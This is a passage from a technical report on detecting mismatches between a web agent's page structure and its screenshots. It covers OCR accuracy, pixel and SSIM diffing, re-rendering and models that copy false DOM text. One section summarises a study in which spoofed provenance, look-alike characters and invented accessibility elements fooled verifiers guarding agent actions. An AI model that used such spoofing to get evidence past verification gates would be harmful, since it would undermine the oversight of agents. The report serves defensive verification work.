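| CSS `text-transform` | "Total" | "TOTAL" | Ignore case |
| Ligatures | "office" | The same word with "ffi" drawn as one shape | Give this misreading a low cost |
| Icon fonts | "shopping_cart" | A picture of a trolley | Identify the font and leave its text out |
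| Truncation | "Free returns within 30 days, less a $15 fee" | "Free returns within 30 days…" | Match the visible part and examine the rest |
| Line breaks | "Subscription" | "Subscrip-" and "tion" on two lines | Join the lines and try removing the hyphen |
| Generated content | "49.00" | "$49.00", with the sign added by a stylesheet | Read the pseudo-element's `content` |
| Input values | An input element with no text inside | "12 Mill Lane" | Read the field's current value |

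Some of these remedies can hide material differences if the checker applies them too broadly. When text is truncated, the checker should also search the hidden text for numbers (such as the $15 fee), dates and negative words, and report any it finds. It should also check the generated dollar sign, because another stylesheet could add a euro sign to the same digits.

Form controls need their own rules. A closed drop-down menu shows only the selected option, while the DOM contains all of them, so the checker should compare the screenshot with only that option. For a password field, it should check for a row of dots.

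Icon fonts can also make OCR report letters that are not in the page text. Many store their pictures under character codes with no standard meaning, and OCR may read a round icon as the letter O. The checker can ignore an OCR result of one or two characters when its box coincides with an element in a known icon font.

### Fonts that disguise ordinary characters

Some websites use custom fonts to disguise text from programs that read the DOM. The DOM contains rarely used character codes that the font draws as ordinary digits, so a program gets meaningless symbols where a person sees a normal number. Han encountered this while building WebFovea, which works mainly from screenshots but has a tool, read_text, for confirming a value it has already read. The tool returns up to 600 characters of DOM text near a given label. If the text contains disguised characters, the tool replaces each one with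 "?" and reports how many it replaced.

Discarding every passage with such characters would have been simpler, but on one site they made up only 3.5% of a line and were the value the agent needed. This example is also a good reason not to use a fixed edit-distance threshold. If OCR read the line perfectly, its normalised distance from the DOM text would be about 0.035, less than half that of the wrong order total. A checker would accept the line as a match even though the structured record lacked the value the agent needed.

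A consistency check can treat each disguised character as unknown. If the DOM contains "Population: ???" and the screenshot shows "Population: 482", the known parts agree, and the checker should report the number as pixel-only text. The checker may also be able to work out what the characters mean. If one code lines up with a 4 in every OCR reading on the page, it almost certainly stands for 4. If it lines up with a 7 in one place and a 4 everywhere else, the checker should recheck the 7. It should also test the mapping before using it on another page, since the site may use a different font there.

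Fonts that draw one ordinary digit as another are harder to find. If the DOM contains a standard "4" and the font draws it as a 5, the character code is normal. Comparing the DOM with OCR output still reveals the conflict, but doesn't show that the font caused it.

WebFovea's tests of read_text also show that finding the right text by its label is hard. The agent used the tool in five of six selected tasks, but the tool neither fixed nor broke any of them. The model often searched for short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements. A checker with bounding boxes can avoid much of this ambiguity by looking up the text at the position where OCR found the value.

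### OCR accuracy on screenshots

Accuracy figures from interface screenshots are the most relevant, since scanned documents have different fonts, layouts and defects. In LiveWorkspace, Xiao and colleagues compared text recovered from screenshots with text from the rendered pages' DOM, which is close to what a consistency check does. PP-OCRv6, an OCR model released in 2026, recovered 96.8% of the text, with an exact-match rate of 93.3%. At that rate, a screen with 40 pieces of text would have two or three mismatches even if the displayed text and the DOM text were identical.

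*MobileDreamer* gives a breakdown by type of error. Three people checked the output of PaddleOCR-VL, another OCR model, on 300 randomly chosen screenshots. Of the interface elements that the model reported, 96.8% were correct, and it found 88.7% of those it should have reported. The types of OCR error correspond to different types of false positive:

| OCR error | Share of screenshots with at least one | False positive it could cause |
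|---|---|---|
| Missed element | 23.4% | Structure-only text |
| Misread text | 12.5% | Conflicting values |
| Invented element | 5.2% | Pixel-only text |

If the same rates applied to a 50-step browser session, about 12 steps would have a missed element and six would have misread text. The rates come from phone screens, and desktop pages usually contain more text, so the share of affected steps could be higher. Normalisation and exact rules would prevent some false flags, but when OCR misses an element, there is no string to correct. A checker should therefore crop the area where the text should appear and run OCR again before reporting that the text exists only in the page structure.

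The type of screen also affects the results. In an audit reported in *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026), reviewers passed 95% of OCR outputs from clean chat screenshots, 85% from captures of emails and pages, and 78% from screenshots with mixed interface elements. Pairs of reviewers agreed fairly well, with kappa values of about 0.72 to 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

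OCR has particular trouble with small text. *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* (2025) tested Google's OCR service and GPT-4o, an older model that can read images, on plain black-and-white text of different sizes. Both systems' error rates began to rise steeply when lower-case letters were 6 to 7 pixels tall. In common fonts, these letters are about half the font size, so the errors start to climb at a font size of roughly 12 to 14 pixels in a screenshot with a device pixel ratio of 1. Many pages use this size or smaller for fees, footnotes and renewal terms.

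Taking the screenshot at a device pixel ratio of 2 doubles the letters' height and should avoid much of the problem. Shrinking an image from 1,920 to 1,440 pixels, as in Han's tests, would cut a 7-pixel letter to just over 5 pixels. A logger should therefore save the full-size screenshot for OCR, even if the agent receives a smaller copy.

Text inside photographs is even harder for OCR to read. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) transcribed the text in 100 images from the web, including screenshots and product pictures, and compared it with the output of OCR engines, ignoring word order. PaddleOCR had an accuracy of 0.579, EasyOCR 0.426 and Tesseract 0.168. The images varied widely in quality, so these results are a poor guide to ordinary interface text, but they suggest that a checker should treat words in photographs as less certain. Tesseract was faster than EasyOCR in *WebPII*,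 taking 453 milliseconds per image on a CPU, while EasyOCR took 715 on a GPU.

OCR software can also locate text imprecisely, even when it recognises the letters. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) reports a text-detection score, combining precision and recall, of 86.2% for its model across 16 categories. Several of these categories, such as handwriting and ancient text, rarely appear on web pages. The general vision-language models in the paper's comparison located text much less precisely.

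Accuracy can be far lower for languages that the software wasn't designed to read. *From Zero to OCR* (2026) describes a new OCR system for a script that existing tools didn't support. Its character error rate, the total edit distance divided by the length of the correct text, was 13.52% on five pages rendered in a browser (204 edits in 1,509 characters). If errors were independent, about three-quarters of ten-letter words would contain at least one error (1 − 0.8648¹⁰). A checker that compared every word would be of little use on such pages, though it might still be able to compare prices and dates if they used familiar digits.

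### Error rates for DOM, OCR and accessibility verifiers

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, tested a system that checks an agent's claims against several records before the agent acts. For example, an agent about to click a button may claim that the button exists and has a certain label. Separate programs called verifiers look for evidence in the DOM, the accessibility tree and the screenshot, which they read with Tesseract OCR. Each verifier can issue a certificate that supports the claim, and a gate blocks the action unless every required certificate is present.

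In Zhang, Zheng and Yang's system, a false positive is a trusted certificate for a claim that the evidence doesn't support. The corresponding error in a consistency check is a miss, where the program approves something it should have questioned. They measured false positives with 1,700 artificial attacks, 100 in each of 17 categories, before and after improving the verifiers.

| Verifier | Attack | Error rate before | Error rate after |
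|---|---|---|---|
| DOM | False information about where data came from | 100% | 0% |
| DOM | Five others, including hidden elements and mismatched aria-labels | 0% | 0% |
| OCR | Look-alike characters, in two categories | 100% | 0% |
| OCR | Four others, including tiny and nearly transparent text | 0% | 0% |
| Accessibility tree | Invented element | 100% | 0% |
| Accessibility tree | Four others, including false names and roles | 100% | 100% |

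After the improvements, the gate blocked all 1,700 attacks, including those that fooled the accessibility verifier, because it also used the other evidence. Zhang, Zheng and Yang give an upper confidence limit of 0.22% for the gate's failure rate. That limit assumes 1,700 independent tests, but the attacks within a category were probably very similar, since every verifier's error rate in every category was either 0% or 100%. The results are therefore closer to 17 tests than to 1,700.

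The zeros for tiny and nearly transparent text mean that the OCR verifier didn't issue a trusted certificate for such text, not that it detected the text and reported a disagreement.

The system's needless blocks are its closest equivalent to false positives in a consistency check. In a test with a live browser, it held back five of 35 harmless actions for the user to confirm because it couldn't verify the websites. Zhang, Zheng and Yang also report 117 cases in which the gate blocked an action based on evidence extracted by software but would have allowed it with ideal evidence. In one passage they say these cases came from a test of 500 items, and in another from a replay with 4,795 comparisons, so we can't calculate a reliable rate.

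The two look-alike attacks affect text matching because a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" look the same but have different character codes, and NFKC doesn't convert one into the other. One of the improvements detects such characters with Unicode's table of look-alikes, and another uses a compact fingerprint of the text's appearance. A consistency checker can use the same table to avoid flagging ordinary words that look identical on the screen. It should still report substitutions in web addresses and account names, since software will treat the two spellings as different even though they look the same in the screenshot.

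## Comparing two images of the same page

Comparing OCR output with page text checks only words. A screenshot also shows ticked boxes, highlighted options and product photographs. A visual diff can check these because it compares two images pixel by pixel, but a checker first has to make an image from the structured record.

### Re-rendering the saved page

To re-render a page, a checker loads the saved DOM in a browser and takes a new screenshot. If the structured record is accurate and complete, the new image should match the recorded one.

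1. Open the saved DOM in the browser version that the session used, with the same window size, device pixel ratio and scroll position.
2. Block the page's scripts, which could change the DOM or fetch a newer price.
3. Supply the stylesheets, fonts, images and form values from the time of the session.
4. Take a screenshot and compare it with the recorded one.
5. For each region that differs, find the elements whose boxes overlap it and compare their text with OCR output.

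The last step is necessary because a visual diff shows where two images differ but not what the difference means. The order page would give these results:

| Element | Re-rendered image | Recorded screenshot | Do the images differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order total | "$49.00" | "$59.00" | Yes |
| Fine print | Text at 5% opacity | Text at 5% opacity | No |
| Delivery date | Covered by the banner | Covered by the banner | No |
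| Payment button | "Pay now" | "Pay now" | No |
| Price chart | Blank | A line chart | Yes |

Re-rendering finds only two of the five differences because it tests whether the saved DOM and styles reproduce the recorded pixels. The fine print passes because the saved styles make it just as faint in the new image. A checker therefore still needs the visibility tests, but it can run them on the re-rendered copy without disturbing the agent's session.

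The price chart differs because a script drew it and the checker has blocked scripts. Every canvas will differ for the same reason, so the checker should report canvases separately as possible pixel-only content. A missing stylesheet can move everything on the page, so if most of the image differs, the re-rendering has probably failed and the checker should report "undecided". This test cannot be run on an accessibility tree, which has no styles to render, and only some logs save enough of the page for it.

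### Checking whether the page was still

Image comparison can also help to separate conflicting values from stale snapshots. The logger takes one screenshot just before it saves the DOM and another just after. The order total could then produce any of these results:

| Earlier screenshot | DOM | Later screenshot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$49.00" | "$49.00" | "$59.00" | The total changed after the DOM capture, so the snapshot is stale |
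| "$59.00" | "$49.00" | "$59.00" | The page was still, and the values conflict |
| "$49.00" | "$59.00" | "$59.00" | The total changed before the DOM capture, and the later screenshot matches |

The second explanation isn't certain. A script may have changed the total from $59.00 to $49.00 just before the DOM capture, and the browser may not have drawn the new value before the later screenshot. Waiting a fraction of a second before that screenshot makes this less likely, but it also gives the page more time to change.

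### Colour distance between pixels

Mapbox's *pixelmatch* is a small open-source program that many testing tools use to compare screenshots. It requires two images of equal size and returns the number of pixels that differ. For each pixel, it takes the differences in red, green and blue (r, g and b, on a scale of 0 to 255) and converts them to one difference in brightness, Y, and two in colour, I and Q:

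Y = 0.299r + 0.587g + 0.114b
I = 0.596r − 0.274g − 0.322b
Q = 0.212r − 0.523g + 0.311b

distance = 0.5053Y² + 0.299I² + 0.1957Q²

Brightness has the largest weight because people notice changes in brightness more easily than changes in hue. Two pixels count as different if the distance between them is greater than 35,215 × t², where 35,215 is the largest possible distance and t is a threshold between 0 and 1 (0.1 by default).

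For two shades of grey, I and Q are zero and Y is the difference between their values. At the default threshold, the greys must be at least 27 levels apart to count as different, but the fine print on the order page differs from its background by only 13. If the renewal sentence were in the recorded screenshot but missing from the re-rendered copy, pixelmatch would report no differing pixels there. Detecting it would require a threshold below about 0.049.

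The program also tries to ignore anti-aliasing, the smoothing of edges on letters and shapes, which can differ slightly between computers. According to *Pixelmatch Algorithm*, a guide to the program, pixelmatch checks the eight neighbours of each differing pixel for the change in brightness typical of a smoothed edge. A pixel on such an edge usually has a darker neighbour on one side and a lighter one on the other, with flat colour beyond them. If pixelmatch finds this pattern in either image, it doesn't count the pixel.

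Ignoring differences caused by edge smoothing prevents many false positives, but small letters consist largely of edge pixels, so the program may also ignore part of a real change in small text. A checker can turn this option off when both images come from the same browser on the same machine, since the smoothing should then be identical.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns within small windows, often 11 pixels square, instead of comparing single pixels. For a window x in one image and the matching window y in the other, the formula is:

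SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures whether the two windows are light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by very small numbers. Identical windows score 1. The score for a whole image is the average over all its windows.

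SSIM can detect the missing fine print. Suppose the letters fill a quarter of a window in the screenshot, and the same window is plain white in the re-rendered image. The mean brightness is 251.75 in the screenshot and 255 in the re-rendered image, so the part of the formula that compares means is almost exactly 1. The variances are 31.7 and 0, and the covariance is 0, so the other part is 58.5 / (31.7 + 58.5), or 0.65. The window therefore scores about 0.65, although pixelmatch would count no differing pixels in it at its default setting.

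The same sensitivity can cause false positives. Faint compression noise on a plain background creates variance in one image but not the other, so SSIM works best on losslessly compressed screenshots. Fási's *Visual Diffing* describes a testing tool that offers both methods and recommends pixelmatch for most uses. Fási considers SSIM more tolerant of small rendering differences, which is true of slight changes in overall brightness but not of faint text on white.

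### A one-digit change on a whole page

Many visual tests allow a certain percentage of the pixels to differ. The example settings in *Visual Regression Testing*, the manual for the web testing tool Vitest, allow 1%, or 10% for elements that contain a lot of text. Vitest has no default limit, so developers choose their own.

The order page's window has 1,280 × 800 = 1,024,000 pixels. Suppose that the digit after the dollar sign is 10 pixels wide and 18 pixels tall, and that changing it from 4 to 5 alters 90 of those 180 pixels. The share of differing pixels depends on the area the checker measures:

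| Area | Pixels in the area | Differing pixels | Share | Result at 1% | Result at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole window | 1,024,000 | 90 | 0.009% | Match | Match |
| Box of the order total | 1,440 | 90 | 6.25% | Difference | Match |
| Densest 16 × 16 square | 256 | About 80 | 31% | Difference | Difference |

With a threshold of 1% of the whole window, 10,240 pixels could change without a flag, more than a hundred times as many as the digit alters. The page would pass even if the entire order total were missing. Averaging SSIM over the page has the same weakness. The digit affects about 560 of roughly a million SSIM windows, so even if all 560 scored zero, the page would score 0.9994.

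The last row of the table uses a newer version of *pixelmatch* to find the largest number of differing pixels in any square of a chosen size. Noise from graphics hardware tends to be scattered, so it rarely fills one small square, while a changed digit does. PDFium's *pixel diff util*, part of the PDF engine's test code, similarly calculates the worst squared error in any window.

A checker that has the element boxes can compare each box separately, which also identifies the element that changed. The densest-square method is still useful for regions without an element, such as pixel-only text.

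### Thresholds for text regions

The tool Fási describes can find text regions with OCR and compare them using a more tolerant threshold than it uses for the rest of the page, because operating systems draw the same font differently. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether a code change has broken the layout.

A consistency check must be sensitive to small differences in text, because one can mean a different price. The checker should compare the words in text regions with the DOM and use a tolerant image threshold only for photographs and decoration. If it must compare text as images, it should use a strict threshold and make sure both images come from the same environment.

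Fási's tool also detects vertical shifts. If a notice at the top of a page pushes everything down by 40 pixels, an ordinary visual diff reports changes throughout the page. The tool looks for rows of pixels that match at a different height and reports the inserted rows instead. On a re-rendered page, the same method could show that the only real difference is a missing banner.

### Why identical content produces different images

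According to Vitest, screenshots of the same page differ between computers mainly because Windows, macOS and Linux draw fonts differently. Graphics drivers, browser versions and settings also matter, as does whether the browser runs in headless mode, without a visible window. Even on a single computer, the blinking cursor in a text field can make two screenshots differ. The comparison tool *looks same* ignores the cursor by default.

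In *An Empirical Study of Web Visual Flakiness*, Pei, Sohn and Papadakis (2026) analysed 262 cases in which a page's appearance varied unpredictably between runs or environments. They found 144 in the code histories of 31 open-source projects and 118 in Chromium's bug reports. They identified candidates by searching for words such as "flaky" and "intermittent" together with words about appearance, then checked each one by hand.

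They classed 157 cases (59.9%) as structural, meaning that the presence, position or timing of elements varied, and the other 105 (40.1%) as stylistic, meaning that elements were in place but looked different. The fixes in the table come only from the open-source projects.

| Type | What varies | Cases | Most common fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM structure (structural) | Elements are missing, late or incomplete | 59 (22.5%) | Coordinate elements with events (23 of 34) |
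| DOM layout (structural) | Elements move or overlap | 36 (13.7%) | Use a grid or flexbox layout (6 of 17) or set explicit sizes (5 of 17) |
| Timing of visual triggers (structural) | A response such as keyboard focus comes too early or too late | 62 (23.7%) | Add a delay (26 of 50) or coordinate elements with events (14 of 50) |
| Style interpretation (stylistic) | Browsers apply style rules differently | 80 (30.5%) | Make the CSS more compatible (33 of 35) |
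| Style loading (stylistic) | Fonts or stylesheets arrive late | 25 (9.5%) | Preload or cache the files (4 of 8) |

In one structural case, a text box sometimes failed to receive keyboard focus when the user chose "Edit". The developers fixed this by adding a 5-millisecond delay. In a stylistic case in Chromium, a custom font loaded late, so the browser temporarily used another font with different spacing.

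Structural cases made up 70.1% of the cases from the open-source projects and 47.5% of those from Chromium, so the overall split depends partly on how many cases came from each source. The split is also based on problems that developers recorded, so it doesn't show what share of screenshots will differ.

Re-rendering removes some of these causes because the saved DOM no longer changes. An element that arrived late is either in the snapshot or missing from it. Fonts that load late and differences in style interpretation remain, so the checker has to control them when it renders the copy.

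### Capturing a stable image

Vitest recommends taking every screenshot in the same environment, such as a Docker container, which packages a program with a fixed set of supporting software. It also advises setting the window size, waiting for fonts to load and disabling animations. For a consistency check, the re-rendering environment should match the agent's, including its operating system and fonts.

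A checker can safely disable animations in the re-rendered copy, but a logger that did so during the session would change the page the agent was using. Disabling them only in the copy can make the two images differ. If the recorded screenshot shows a message halfway through fading in, the copy may show it at full opacity.

Developers can also mask areas that change often, such as clocks and advertisements. A consistency checker should return "undecided" for a masked area, since the mask could hide a difference the checker is meant to find, such as one in the order total.

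To deal with pages that are still loading, Vitest captures them repeatedly:

1. Take a screenshot, or use the stored reference image if there is one.
2. Take another screenshot and compare the two.
3. If they match, treat the page as stable.
4. If they differ, keep the newer image and return to step 2.
5. Stop if the time limit runs out.

A logger could adapt this loop by saving the DOM between each pair of screenshots. When the screenshots match, it keeps them with that DOM. It should require an exact match, because a tolerance of 1% of the page's pixels would treat the page as stable even if a price had changed. An exact match is realistic because both images come from the same browser moments apart.

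A video or animated advertisement can prevent two images of the whole page from ever matching. The logger can instead compare regions separately and record that the order total did not change while the advertisement moved. The logger can also wrongly treat a page as stable. An image carousel that changes every five seconds looks stable between changes, and a page waiting for a slow server can look stable before the price arrives.

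### Separating real differences from harmless ones

Web developers have faced a similar problem for years when checking whether a page looks right in different browsers. *Browserbite* (Saar, Dumas and colleagues, 2015) describes a commercial tool that compares screenshots without using the DOM. It finds corners in each image, joins nearby corners into regions, and matches regions by position, size and orientation. If a region has no match, the tool searches the surrounding area for similar pixels.

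Saar and colleagues tested the tool on 140 popular Estonian websites, comparing Firefox and Internet Explorer against Chrome as the reference. It found nearly all the pages with real problems (recall was 0.98), but its precision was only 0.66, so about a third of its reports were false. It flagged about 20,000 regions as candidate differences.

To remove false candidates, Saar and colleagues labelled 2,400 by hand and trained two classifiers. The inputs included each region's size, position and brightness pattern, and how closely it matched the other image. A decision tree reached a precision of 0.85 and a neural network reached 0.963, but recall fell to 0.78 and 0.887 respectively. The classifiers' precision can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.66, because that figure was calculated over whole pages and theirs over regions in a sample that was deliberately half real and half false.

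Grewal, Graham and colleagues (2025) worked with Mozilla on *XBIDetective*, which uses a vision-language model to compare pages in Firefox and Chrome. The tool takes five screenshots in each browser and overlays them, so that moving parts such as carousels look blended. The model first identifies advertisements, then other changing content, and then looks for differences in the rest of the page. It also rates how serious each difference is.

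The test used 1,052 websites from bug reports. A manual check found a real difference between the browsers on 243 sites, no visible difference on 538, and unusable screenshots for 271. The best version, a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 79% accurate. Averaged over the four severity labels, one of which means "no difference", its precision was 72% and its recall was 59%. A program that always reported agreement would have been about 69% accurate, because that share of the usable pairs looked the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model now, so a current one might do better.

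The tests that omitted earlier stages are more informative for a consistency check. When Grewal and colleagues left out the search for advertisements, the accuracy of another version, based on a reasoning model, fell from 77% to 68%. When they left out the search for changing content, it fell to 73%. The fine-tuned version's accuracy fell to 76% in both cases. Telling a comparer which parts of a page are expected to change therefore seems to help.

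Pop-ups remained a problem. The fine-tuned version wrongly reported no difference for 106 websites, and 31 of these errors involved a pop-up. In a larger run, cookie notices that appeared in only one browser caused false positives. Grewal and colleagues also compared two versions of Firefox and found fewer false positives and false negatives, which suggests that re-rendering in the session's own browser should be easier than comparing different browsers.

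*Does It Render Everywhere?* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents XCompat, a tool that uses both the DOM and screenshots. One part looks for faults that affect the whole page, such as content wider than the screen, unexpected blank space or overlapping elements. The other compares the proportions and visibility of matching elements. XCompat reports a fault if either part finds one.

On 408 pairs of renderings, XCompat had a precision of 0.917 and a recall of 0.889, and took 0.127 seconds per pair once the renderings were ready. Eight of its 19 errors were false positives, caused by small changes in position that people would hardly notice. But the test pages were static and written by AI tools, and most faults appeared when a desktop page was shown on a phone. XCompat would not detect a wrong digit in an order total, because the box around it would have the same proportions.

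Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the same task. Both did worse when given screenshots as well as the DOM. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.851 to 0.779 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.856 to 0.728 for Opus 4.8. Guo and colleagues suggest that full-page screenshots distracted the models with harmless visual differences. Most faults in this test involved layout, which the DOM describes well, so the result may not apply to prices or hidden text.

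All three tools compare new renderings of a page in different environments, so their scores are indirect evidence of how well a checker could compare a re-rendered DOM with a logged screenshot.

### Checking what a canvas shows

Re-rendering leaves a canvas blank, but many canvas programs keep their own list of objects, which a checker can use as a structured record. *Automatically Detecting Visual Bugs in HTML5 &lt;canvas&gt; Games* (Macklon, Antoszko and colleagues, 2022) used this method to find bugs in a browser game.

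The game's list gives the position, size and rotation of each object, and the image file it comes from. The test briefly stops the game from drawing new frames while it saves the list and a screenshot, so both describe the same moment. For each object, it then:

1. Loads the original image and crops, scales or rotates it as the list specifies.
2. Places the image at the expected position on a blank picture of the same size as the canvas.
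3. Removes any part that another object should cover.
4. Cuts the same area out of the screenshot.
5. Compares the two pieces.

Macklon and colleagues wrote a game for the test and introduced 24 faults into it, six of each of four types: state, rendering, layout and appearance. *Exploring the Capabilities of Vision-Language Models to Detect Visual Bugs in HTML5 &lt;canvas&gt; Applications* (2025) defines the first three. An object in the wrong state may be invisible when it should be visible, a rendering fault distorts the object, and a layout fault affects its position, size or layering.

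Comparing individual objects was 100% accurate with three of the measures, including SSIM. Comparing whole screenshots was only 44.6% accurate, because the game's random movements changed more pixels than the faults did. Of these tests, the object comparison is the closest to re-rendering, since it builds the expected image from a structured record saved at the same moment as the screenshot. But a perfect score on 24 artificial faults in one simple game doesn't establish an error rate for other pages, and each game needs its own similarity threshold.

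The method could work for the order page's price chart if the charting program keeps a list of labels and lines and the logger saves it. The checker could then redraw each label at its expected position and compare it with the screenshot. If the script draws the chart directly and keeps no list, the checker has to read the dates and prices with OCR or a vision-language model.

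## Using a vision-language model to compare the records

A rule that compares strings will flag the payment button on the order page, because "Pay now" and "Submit order" have no words in common. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text and answers in ordinary language, can recognise that both labels complete the purchase. It can also read the labels on the price chart, and may recognise that some page text is missing from the screenshot because it belongs to a closed menu.

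The simplest way to use such a model is to give it the screenshot and the page text for a step and ask whether they disagree. This works only if the model still reads the order total from the screenshot when the page text already contains one, and in experiments, models often failed to do so.

### Which record the model follows

Zhang and colleagues, who found 225 natural divergences in a crawl of live websites, also ran a controlled test on 120 pieces of text from real web pages. In one case, they kept a screenshot in which a control reads "Reservations", changed the matching text in the DOM to "Budget Truck", and asked each model what the screen showed. The model had to choose between the two values, so a program could score the answer by matching strings.

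They put the same question under several conditions, changing one record at a time. These three matter most:

| Condition | Screenshot | DOM | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "Reservations" | "Reservations" | Whether the model can do the task |
| Screenshot only | "Reservations" | Not given | Whether the model can read the screen |
| Conflict | "Reservations" | "Budget Truck" | Which record the answer follows |

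Their main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG), excludes text that the model couldn't read in the first place. Let C be the set of probes that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone:

PFG = (number of probes in C where the model gives the DOM's value under conflict) / (number of probes in C)

For example, GPT-5.4 read 111 of the 120 values correctly from the screenshot alone. When it also received the altered DOM, it gave the DOM's value for about 57 of those 111, so its PFG is 0.51.

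| Model | Accuracy, screenshot only | Followed the DOM under conflict, all probes | PFG | Accuracy, small crop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.69 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.57 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
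| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.93 |

Even the model with the smallest gap gave the wrong answer for 30% of the text it had read correctly. The gap stayed above zero for every model after Zhang and colleagues accounted for some probes coming from the same website.

The false values differed greatly from the true ones, with a median normalised edit distance of 0.89. The distance between "$49.00" and "$59.00" is only 0.17, so a model may be even less likely to notice the conflict in the order total.

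To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues blanked out only the false value in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's input. Where the model had followed the DOM, this restored the on-screen answer 63% of the time. Blanking an equal amount of random DOM text did so only 3% of the time, so the model was mostly copying a single string.

Models did better on controls without text. In a test on phone screens where the structure described an icon, image or switch as a text label, five of the seven models still gave answers that matched the screen in 80% to 98% of cases.

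Two people also did the conflict task, with the option of answering that they couldn't tell. They followed the structure on 3% of 120 probes. Only 40 of the probes were web text, and on these the rate was 5%, far below any model's.

### Stale values and missing text

Results on the natural divergences varied widely by type. When an aria-label or title attribute differed from the visible text, the four open models followed the attribute at most 8% of the time. On stale snapshots, they followed the outdated DOM much more often, at 38% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 45% for OS-Atlas-7B, 76% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 88% for InternVL3-8B. Given only the screenshots, the same models were 94% to 96% accurate across the natural divergences.

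This is probably because a stale value looks like a good answer. When a model is asked for a share price, yesterday's price is plausible, but a tooltip about the company isn't. Likewise, "$49.00" is a plausible order total. A model that receives both records is therefore least reliable on the fields that matter most to a checker.

The stale results come from only 42 probes on 11 websites, so the exact rates are uncertain. The 95% lower bound is 0.25 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.75 for InternVL3-8B.

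Models can also label text as visible when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues collected 114 elements that were listed in the structure of Android screens but missing from the screenshots, as two people confirmed. Given both the screenshot and the structure, three of the four open models labeled the missing element visible in 75% to 99% of cases. Qwen3-VL-30B, a larger model, did so in only 19%, although it was among the worst models on web text.

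A further test blurred the on-screen text until it was unreadable and put a false value in the structure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated the false value 84% of the time and InternVL3-8B 92%. The fine print on the order page could cause the same error. A model that can't read a sentence at 5% opacity may find it in the DOM and report that the records agree, when it should report "hidden" or "undecided".

All these rates have limits. The open models are small, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and the three closed models all come from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues queried those three in June 2026 through addresses that can later point to a different version, and stronger models have appeared since. Models rather than people checked the labels in some of the data added after the original 310 probes, apparently including the stale snapshots.

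### Asking directly about a conflict

Zhang and colleagues asked only what the screen showed. A model might do better in a checker, where it would be told to look for disagreement between the records.

Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025), in *CLASH*, tested whether models can detect contradictions between photographs and captions. They changed one detail in each caption, such as the colour of a cat, and asked a multiple-choice question about it. They instructed the model to choose "Conflicting information" if the photograph and caption contradicted each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 88% of cases and GPT-5 in 87%, but most of the open models did so in less than 20%. When the changed detail was a number, GPT-5's rate fell to 76%.

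The best of these results are much more encouraging than the PFG figures, but the task was easier. Each caption was short, and the question pointed to the changed detail. A web page contains dozens of elements, and the error could be in any of them.

For *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into web pages with an average of 39 elements and asked models to find them. OpenAI's o1 found 48% and GPT-4o found 25%, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of elements grew. Both models are old now, and the errors were contradictions within a page rather than between two records of it. Still, the effect of page size is a good reason to ask a model about one field at a time. *CrossCheck-Bench* (2025) reports that 13 models did well at recognising individual items but worse when they had to combine several clues to find a contradiction.

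Models report fewer problems when they aren't asked about them directly. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on exam-style questions with deliberate flaws, including text that contradicted a picture. On average, the models pointed out a flaw in only 33% of cases. Five reasoning models left out of their final answers 46% of the flaws they had identified in the reasoning they wrote beforehand. A checker should therefore ask about conflicts explicitly and require a separate answer for every field, so that the model is less likely to leave out a problem it has noticed.

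### Reading the screenshot without the structure

If a model tends to copy the DOM's value, the most direct remedy is not to give it that value. In blind cropped reading, the model sees only a small piece of the screenshot, and ordinary code does the comparison:

1. Take an element's box from the structured record, convert it to screenshot pixels and crop the image there, with a small margin.
2. Give the model only the crop. Ask it to copy the text exactly, or to answer "no text" or "unreadable".
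3. Compare the answer with the page text in code, using the exact rules for numbers, dates and names.
4. If only the wording differs, give a model the two strings without the image and ask whether the difference would change what a reader believes.

For the order total, the model would return "$59.00" without ever receiving "$49.00", and the code would find the conflict. For the button, it would return "Pay now", and a model could judge in the last step that "Submit order" means nearly the same thing. Code should settle numeric conflicts before that step so that a model judging meaning can't dismiss a ten-dollar difference.

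*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a DOM-consistency verifier with a similar division of work. One model interprets the screen for an agent, and a separate check compares the model's output with the DOM.

The crop results in the table of models support the reading step. All four open models were at least 91% accurate on a crop without the DOM, better than on the full screenshot. But they were choosing between two options, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and copying text without options is harder. Some of their apparent errors may be faults in the web-text labels, since the people or models that checked those labels agreed with the recorded on-screen value only 94% of the time.

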